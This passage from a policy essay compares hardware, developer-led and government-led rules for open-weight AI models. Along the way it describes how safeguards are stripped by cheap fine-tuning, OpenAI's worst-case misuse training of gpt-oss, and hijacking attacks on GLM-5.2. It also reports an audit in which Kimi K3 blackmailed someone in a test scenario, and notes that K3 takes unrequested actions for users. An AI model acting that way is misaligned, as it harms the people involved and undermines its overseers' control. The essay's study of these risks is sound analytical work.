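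The proposed remedy combines attestation, legal liability, safety tests before release and an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Gomes lists hardware measures against five threats. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how much each measure would achieve once a model's weights are public.

| Threat | Hardware measures proposed | Likely effect on open-weight models |
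|---|---|---|
| Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | Records of training runs, and limits on computing by software that has not supplied an attestation | Small, because the job needs so little computing power |
| Copying of a closed model | Encrypted weights in a protected environment | None, because the weights are already public |
| Secret deployment on a large scale | Attestation by each chip | Moderate, in data centres with new chips |
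| Evasion of export controls | Location checks | Indirect, by slowing the development of some models |
| Large-scale misuse, such as hacking | Limits on computing by software that has not supplied an attestation | Moderate for large models and small for others |

NVIDIA's mining limiter slowed a particular calculation when the driver detected it. The proposed chip would do the reverse, slowing all software except programs with an attestation of their identity. It would therefore not need to detect dangerous models.

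Scale AI used 27 chip-hours to train a Nemotron model to decline profiling requests, and removing safeguards might take a similar amount of work. If chips ran unapproved software at a tenth of their normal speed, that work would take 270 chip-hours, or about 34 hours on eight chips. The cost would rise from $186 to $1,860, which would deter few serious criminals. The slowdown would be a bigger obstacle to running a very large model continuously. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, so an attacker who wanted the same speed would need about 640, and a cloud company might well ask why they needed so many.

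Hardware limits are therefore most promising against long attacks that use the largest models. They would do far less against attacks that use small models, and Gomes recognises that many of these models now run on ordinary consumer machines. Researchers running harmless but unapproved software would suffer the same tenfold slowdown as criminals.

The remedy is also in tension with the wish to make poorer countries less dependent on foreign technology companies. A country that downloaded a model freely would still need approval from whoever controlled the attestation keys in its chips, today usually an American company. An international body could share that control, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust it. Gomes accepts that old hardware, attestation on a very large scale and civil liberties all pose difficulties.

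Chip makers have good commercial reasons to build the parts of this scheme that protect their customers' secrets. But limiting what customers can run would make their chips less attractive, so they are unlikely to do it unless a law requires it of them and their rivals.

NVIDIA already requires some cloud companies to install tracking software. Without waiting for new hardware, it could also require them to check who is renting large numbers of chips, investigate reports of attacks from their machines, and close the accounts of customers who carry them out. This would be simpler and cost NVIDIA much less than making a chip that refuses to run unapproved models. It wouldn't stop criminals who use their own computers, but it would make it harder to run the largest open-weight models for an attack.

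## Standards led by the developers of AI models

A chip maker can do little about a dangerous open-weight model once it is public. The developer can act earlier, by testing the model before release and keeping the weights private if the results are bad enough. The leading developers of closed models have written policies for decisions like this.

### From test results to safeguards

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. One set of safeguards, in use since May 2025, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers, which are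 separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's.

Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI can still sell a closed model that reaches this level with stronger safeguards, as it did with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't count on such safeguards, so the threshold nearly determines whether it should publish them.

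### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

OpenAI faced that decision with gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) noted that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are little guide to what a determined attacker could do by retraining the model. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore attacked the larger gpt-oss model themselves.

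They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The test had four main steps:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including questions about errors they had planted in laboratory protocols.
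3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges, mostly from hacking competitions, and gave it a set of security tools.
4. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level. In biology they also compared them with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The biology training helped a good deal, partly because the model no longer refused. But the model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

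The hacking training made little difference. The model hadn't refused these tasks before the training, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve three-quarters of the professional-level challenges if given 367 attempts at each. Somebody searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

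OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then published the weights.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was much more demanding than anything NVIDIA has reported for Nemotron, but a better-equipped attacker might have got more capability out of the model. The training dataset was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product. On the other hand, it didn't give its rivals' open models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was.

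Comparing a new model with existing open models makes sense for a single release, because a model no more capable than one already available adds little danger. But every release raises the baseline for the next comparison. Suppose that models become dangerous at 100 points on some scale, the best open model scores 70, and developers regard an increase of 4 points as small. After eight such releases the best model scores 102, although each developer can truthfully say that it added little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expect that even small open models might eventually reach High.

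### What Moonshot published about Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers used the interval to assess its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The best American closed models, with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

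K3 was therefore well behind the leading closed models at hacking, though ahead of the best open-weight model of a month earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so data collected from Fable would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, a closed developer's safeguards also limited an open-weight model's hacking ability, but the accusation is unproven.

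The government testers didn't report trying to retrain K3 for hacking, so their test was not a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers a copy that Irregular ran itself, and describes K3 as particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack chain.

Moonshot AI gave a technical reason for the 11-day gap. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company said it was working with hosting companies and open-source developers to make the release reliable. It did not name any test result that would have made it keep the weights private. Z.ai's later two-week delay for security partners shows that a Chinese developer can stage a release for safety reasons.

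Moonshot AI's launch post and its model card, *Kimi K3*, contain dozens of scores for coding, office work and vision, but none for misuse. The nearest thing to a safety finding is a warning that K3 can be too proactive and may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot advises users to give it firmer instructions. The company also published a 47-page technical report. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on that report and the release, lists a "cyber-capability evaluation" among the results. That evaluation could be Moonshot's own or the governments'.

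A developer might not want strong safeguards because they can make a model look worse in the comparisons that customers read. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, Moonshot's K3 scored 72.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8. Moonshot disclosed in a footnote that Sol's safeguards had blocked 10 of the 80 tasks. If those tasks counted as failures, and Sol would have solved them at the rate it solved the others, it would have scored about 74 without the blocks and beaten K3.

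Moonshot may have done more safety work than it reported. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, found that the published model refused 86.5% of the unsafe requests in one test and only 4% of the harmless ones, which suggests that someone trained it with some care. But in a made-up scenario that tempted K3 to blackmail someone, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's own service and in 22 to 26% of runs when another company hosted the weights. Moonshot's service filtered requests and let the model reason before answering, while the other setup did neither, so it's unclear from the audit which difference mattered. Still, the results show that tests on a developer's service can be a poor guide to how the weights behave elsewhere. The audit was small, and Moonshot hadn't replied when Agarwal published it.

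### Anthropic's alternative to a ban

Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Three days after the letter, on 27 July, it published a position in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and opposed a ban. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger would be the same whether or not the government published the weights. He also feared that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open weights might add to that risk.

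Amodei proposed three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

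Amodei wrote that the extra risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". To be effective, the testing would have to include China. He thought limited cooperation was possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that wide access favours defenders. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might help an attacker quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years. This argument is strong for pandemics but doesn't apply as easily to hacking, because a software company can sometimes release a fix within days. Amodei wants rigorous tests to settle such questions. Tests before release can measure what a model can do, but not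 how quickly hospitals will install the fixes it helps to find.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but "that has never been my goal".

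Outsiders can't check his goals, but all three of his proposals would probably help Anthropic. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow some of its competitors. Mandatory testing would put more pressure on open developers than on closed ones, because a closed developer whose model did badly could add classifiers and still sell it. This doesn't make the testing unfair, because a neutral test should be harder for an open-weight model to pass if tampering can make the model more dangerous.

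There is also evidence that Anthropic accepts some burdens itself. The tests would apply to Claude too, and the company has proposed a regulator like the US aviation authority to screen advanced models before release. But Axios reports that Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the security flaw that led the government to force two of the company's models off the market for nearly three weeks in the summer.

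### How well revenue predicts a company's position

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all depend on selling closed models, but only Anthropic refused to sign the letter, so revenue alone doesn't explain their positions. OpenAI and Google signed late, when Anthropic was facing criticism for not signing, and signing committed them to nothing. They also publish some open-weight models, so they had less reason to see the letter as an attack on their business.

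Employees' positions are even harder to predict from how their companies make money. Willison reported that 1,324 people at leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government on 28 July to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Using such tools could cost their employers a lot of money, though the signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

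Revenue seems to be a better guide to what companies release, as Google's choices about Gemma and Gemini suggest. OpenAI published gpt-oss after finding that even a version trained for misuse was generally less capable than o3. This was reassuring about safety, but it also meant the free model was unlikely to replace OpenAI's best paid ones. Since safety and commercial interest both supported the release, an outsider can't tell which one decided it.

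Closed developers would have a conflict of interest if they wrote the rules for everybody. Suppose an open-weight release would leave society $4 billion better off but take $1 billion of sales from a closed developer. The developer would gain from a threshold low enough to block the release. It also has much the same incentive as a chip maker to neglect the harm its own closed models do to others. Its rules may therefore be too strict for open competitors and too lenient for itself. Applying the same threshold to open and closed models would help if somebody other than the developer checked the results.

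### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying a model if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the model reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The US government had meanwhile prioritized competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought some of the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build, and cited a RAND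 report that described protecting weights against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also gave competition as a reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

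The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and grades its own progress. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

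According to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced and says it applied them even when it wasn't sure a model had passed the threshold, so those who concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything went too far.

But the competition argument weakens the case for lab-led standards in general. A promise to pause matters only when keeping it would make a company fall behind its rivals, and Anthropic gave that situation as a reason for dropping its promise. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, so nobody found out whether it would have paused.

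The argument is even stronger for open-weight models, because attackers need only one careless release. A voluntary threshold can delay the first release of a dangerous model, which gives defenders time to prepare, but it can't stop a developer that hasn't adopted it.

### Comparing lab-led and supplier-led standards

| Test | Lab-led standards | Supplier-led standards |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mainly misuse prevention, especially weapons and hacking | Mainly file integrity and deployer security |
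| Cost | Can delay or stop a release, but the developer can change the rule | Seldom require the author to give up a sale or a release |
| Reach | Only developers that adopt them | Mostly voluntary, but customers and suppliers can press others to comply |
| Checking | Some detailed test results, but outsiders rarely see how a developer reached its decision | Signatures are easy to check, decisions about releases are not |

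Standards led by AI developers have a better scope than those led by compute suppliers because they start from harm to third parties. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss could help a novice create a biological threat, whereas NVIDIA's risk formula does not include the number of victims. But a policy on dangerous capabilities does little to help a company that has downloaded a poisoned file.

Safeguards also have drawbacks for closed developers. When Anthropic's Fable refuses a request, the system can pass it to a weaker model. Moonshot reports that this happened on 35% of the tasks when it ran Fable through SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, and that it may have lowered Fable's score. Few customers would choose this, so Anthropic is giving up some performance to prevent misuse. That is still a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a profitable model.

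Outside checks are limited in both cases. Anthropic chooses the reviewers of its risk reports, and its models did not yet require a review when it introduced the reports. Testing a closed model also depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after he used its models in tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI's systems may have had no good way to distinguish an auditor from an attacker, a problem that Hugging Face's investigators also ran into.

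Suppliers have influence over model developers that rival developers lack, but they haven't used it to prevent misuse. NVIDIA began offering K3 on its own website on 20 August. NVIDIA's (2026) description of the model lists the testing methods as "Undisclosed", repeats some of Moonshot's capability scores and makes users responsible for adding guardrails. The description omits the British and American finding, published four weeks earlier, that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. NVIDIA could refuse to host K3 until Moonshot published misuse tests, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can't make Moonshot publish them.

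## Standards led by governments

A government could require Moonshot to publish misuse tests before offering its models in that country, and fine the company if it refused. The same rule could bind NVIDIA, Anthropic and a little-known start-up, whether or not they had signed any agreement. Public bodies can also use secret intelligence and ask for records that a company would not show a rival. For a report published in November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about Chinese models, and reviewed internal evaluation records.

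But a fine can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Governments also have fewer AI specialists than the leading developers, and they want to promote industries and win elections.

### From watching open weights to testing them

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, examined whether the government should restrict open weights. In its chapter on the dangers, *Public Safety*, the agency accepted that nobody could feasibly reverse a release, and noted that removing the safeguards from one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200. But it thought that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did, and it judged the added risk of hacking uncertain.

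NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act, but not restrict open weights yet. This was sensible for the models of 2024, but AISI's tests of newer models show that the part about hacking is now out of date. NTIA also observed that harm is easier to prevent when the organisation running a model wants to avoid it than when the organisation intends it, which is still true.

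Much of the evidence now comes from CAISI, which belongs to the same department and has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI found that in November 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. The following spring, DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. By June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall.

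CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on servers it rented, so Z.ai had no control over the test. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw, so an attacker may only need to leave out the malicious wording. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. It did better at protecting its user. CAISI tried 31 published attacks, and none hijacked it.

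CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It published the results 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, so they could inform defenders but not affect the release.

UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3 before anyone could download the weights. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). UK AISI planned to test K3 again once the weights were public.

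This is roughly the right time for a government test. But neither agency had said beforehand what score would be too high, and neither could have stopped a Chinese company from publishing the model anyway.

### The June order against Anthropic

The American government has shown it can act fast against a closed model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

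That month the administration also restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models over a security flaw. Security professionals objected to the order, which kept both models off the market for nearly three weeks until the government let them return.

The objection deserves weight because a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to the people who fix them. Hugging Face had trouble investigating its break-in when closed models refused to analyse the attack, and an order that removes a model leaves its users with even less help. Foreign customers also learned that the US government could cut off an American service at short notice, which gives them a reason to run open-weight models on their own machines. A hasty restriction on closed models can therefore push people towards models that nobody can restrict.

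A short suspension might still have been right if the flaw was as bad as officials feared, but Anthropic had no published rule specifying which flaw would lead to a suspension or what repair would end it. Uncertainty affected others too. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its newest tools while officials finished their testing rules.

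### A testing framework that leaves out open weights

Officials showed those rules to the leading AI companies on 4 August. Under the framework, a developer would voluntarily submit a closed American model for testing if the model had state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Open-weight models from American companies would be exempt, and Ramkumar names NVIDIA as one of the developers that would benefit. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models, citing three people familiar with the policy.

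One argument against heavy regulation is that open-weight models still trail the best closed ones at hacking, which gives defenders time to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The administration also worries that heavy regulation would help China.

But the framework applies only to models with state-of-the-art abilities, so the exemption makes a difference only when an open-weight model reaches that level, which is when a test would matter most. Officials may have anticipated this, since Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that open models exempt at first might still face review after a jump in their abilities.

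Testing before release is also worth more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Suppose a model has a weakness that lets criminals do $10 million of damage a day. If the model is closed and its developer fixes the weakness after 20 days, the damage comes to $200 million. If the model is open-weight and criminals can keep using downloaded copies for two years, it comes to $7.3 billion. Real damage would change over time as victims improved their defences and criminals moved to newer models, but the difference would still be large.

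The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check its exact terms. On 9 September, a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects to the secrecy on competition grounds, because the big companies had seen the rules and most open-source developers had not. Keeping a threshold secret has some security value if it stops developers from training a model to score just below it, but it also prevents anyone from telling whether officials apply the threshold fairly.

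### The argument over Chinese models

Kimi K3's release in July started a debate in Washington about whether Americans should be able to use Chinese open-weight models. The most detailed official case for treating the models as a threat is a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

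The two committees found that American companies already use Chinese models widely, often in ways that are hard to track. They worry about misuse, dependence, hidden behaviour and the copying of American models. They cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The Korean case shows that open-weight models can harm people who don't use them, but it's a weak argument for restricting models by nationality. An equally capable American model would have worked just as well for the attacker. Banning American companies from using DeepSeek would protect them from a hidden flaw in it, but wouldn't stop misuse, as Amodei argued about such bans.

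The committees also write that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in critical areas such as hacking. They rely partly on an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model released five months earlier. Barry's less alarming estimate is six to seven months. The two figures measure different things, so both could be right, but the developer competes with Z.ai, and Congress should be careful about relying on its evidence.

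So far the debate has not produced a general ban on foreign models. The House Homeland Security Committee groups its recommendations under five aims: building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and working with allies on lasting rules. Z.ai is on a Commerce Department blacklist, which limits what American companies may sell to it but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley advises companies to treat a model's foreign origin as something to check carefully, not as a bar to using the model.

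Building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models would benefit NVIDIA, which already publishes one. It might reduce American dependence on China, but criminals can also use each additional capable open-weight model.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Jensen Huang signed for NVIDIA. In Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the commitments come in four layers:

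1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

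The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

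Whether any of this covers open weights depends on the meaning of "deploying" and "frontier", because the signatories speak of companies "training and deploying frontier models". A company could reasonably argue that publishing weights isn't deployment, because other people then run the model. NVIDIA could also argue that Nemotron isn't a frontier model under the narrow definition in its own risk assessment.

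The first layer is poorly suited to open-weight models because a developer can't monitor downloaded copies. The deadlines announced in December focus particularly on preventing models from getting into other systems "in unexpected ways", as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House. That focus addresses accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but not deliberate misuse.

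NVIDIA could still use the accord to govern its releases. Its auditor could ask whether the company had tested Nemotron for tampering, and its board committee could refuse to approve a release without such a test. NVIDIA's minimum standards will show whether it intends to do this. If they don't cover published weights, the accord will have changed little for the models that NVIDIA most wants people to use.

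None of the four layers concerns chip sales. NVIDIA doesn't promise to check who rents large numbers of its chips or to cut off a cloud company that ignores reports of attacks. Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Intel didn't sign, so most of the big American compute suppliers have made no commitments under the accord, even as developers.

The company being audited chooses and pays its auditors, a problem Anderson also saw in the Common Criteria. The government could reduce this problem by approving a list of auditors or requiring auditors to publish their findings. The accord still has some legal force, because American consumer law allows the Federal Trade Commission to act against a company that deceives customers about its practices, which could include breaking a public promise.

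### The European Union's limit for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act is binding and covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Publishing weights for download counts as offering a model. The Act partly exempts open models. Their developers don't have to give certain technical documents to regulators or to companies that build on the model, but Cooley notes that they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These remaining duties do very little to prevent misuse.

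To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to let people use, modify and share the model freely. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for some uses or above a certain number of users. Some Chinese developers have begun to use such licences for large customers, according to the House investigation, so they may lose the exemption.

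The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens in the training data

A model using 30 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is under the limit. With 100 billion parameters per token, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the limit can try to show that the model is safe enough not to count.

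Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties still apply when the weights are open, although protecting a model from theft has little purpose once anyone can download it.

Computing power is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger. A developer that distils a stronger model, or trains a small one mainly for hacking, may stay well below the limit. Stripping safeguards from a model takes far less computing power than the limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model usually takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third as much computing power as the original training did. For a model right at the limit, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The 27 chip-hours that Scale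 AI spent on training Nemotron to refuse profiling requests would come to about 10²⁰ operations, assuming a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. A similar job that removed refusals would use less than a 30,000th of the cut-off.

Under the Act, these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, test a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

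The maximum fine for NVIDIA, 3% of last financial year's revenue, would be about $6.5 billion. A 28% chance of that fine would be enough to cancel the supplier's $1.8 billion net gain in the invented example of a harmful release. However, NVIDIA would face such a fine only as the developer of Nemotron. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on their developers, so those duties don't apply to a company that only sells the chips for somebody else's model.

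An order to withdraw a model would not affect existing copies, so the Act will work best if the threat of a fine makes developers test models before they publish them. It's too early to say how well the threat does this, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

### China's rules on services and exports

Chinese law regulates AI services more closely than model weights. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must meet content requirements, and many services need a security assessment and registration before launch. Under the accompanying technical standard, a service is expected to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

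That is a clearer threshold than anything in the White House accord. But much of the testing concerns content the state regards as harmful, including political content. It also covers only the service as its operator runs it, not what the model will do after someone else fine-tunes it. A company that only publishes weights for people abroad may not be offering a regulated service.

The Chinese government has encouraged open-weight releases. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committees see this as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Developers also have ordinary reasons to publish weights, such as attracting customers who wouldn't trust a service hosted in China.

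The policy may be changing, since Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and said one aim was to prevent misuse. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The controls would give Beijing some power over what developers publish next. It is unclear whether officials would use that power to stop a dangerous release or to keep a valuable model from rivals.

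### Governments' own interests

A government represents many people whom a supplier can ignore. If criminals use an open-weight model against American hospitals, American voters may blame the administration, so it bears more of the external harm than NVIDIA does. It has much less reason to care about hospitals in Brazil. Weights cross borders easily, so a national government can approve a release that helps its own industry while much of the harm falls abroad.

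American officials are open about wanting to help the industry. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI says its tasks include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation promoted exports of American AI and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

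This doesn't make CAISI's tests wrong. CAISI disclosed its methods in the GLM-5.2 assessment and reported some results favorable to the Chinese model, including its resistance to hijacking. AISI, which answers to a different government, found much the same gap in hacking ability. The rivalry probably affects which models CAISI chooses to examine publicly, and how politicians present the results, more than it affects the scores.

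Concern about Chinese competition also helps to explain the exemption for American open weights. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's strategy of focusing on the most advanced models could lose ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A government worried about this will hesitate to slow down NVIDIA's or Meta's releases. The EU has similar reasons to be lenient with open models, because its own developers, such as Mistral, publish them.

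The American government has also had a direct financial interest in chip sales, through its 25% share of NVIDIA's licensed H200 sales to China. If those sales had reached the $50 billion a year that Huang once estimated for the whole Chinese market, the government would have received $12.5 billion a year. NVIDIA has since stopped making these sales, so the arrangement brings in nothing from new ones. Even so, a government that takes a cut of a supplier's sales takes on some of the supplier's incentives. In August 2025, the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel.

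### How public rules do on the four tests

| Test | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misuse of frontier models, with open weights exempt from the testing framework | Misuse of models above the systemic-risk limit, little below it | Mainly content that services show to the public, with misuse one aim of the draft export rules |
| Cost | No stated result blocks a release | Fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | A service can't launch without meeting the requirements, but publishing weights is mostly free |
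| Reach | Six companies under the accord | Any developer offering a model in the EU | Services in mainland China, and exports if the draft takes effect |
| Checking | Auditors whom the companies hire, and a testing framework that officials kept secret | Regulators can demand documents and run tests | Regulators see the assessments, but outsiders see little |

The EU does best on all four, at least on paper, because it can punish a developer for failing to look for harm to strangers. Its weakness is that many models fall below the limit. The American system has the best technical evidence on open weights but attaches almost no consequences to it.

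Neither the EU nor the United States has asked compute suppliers to help prevent misuse by the people who use their chips. American export rules come closest, but they depend on where a chip is and who owns it.

### Sharing the work

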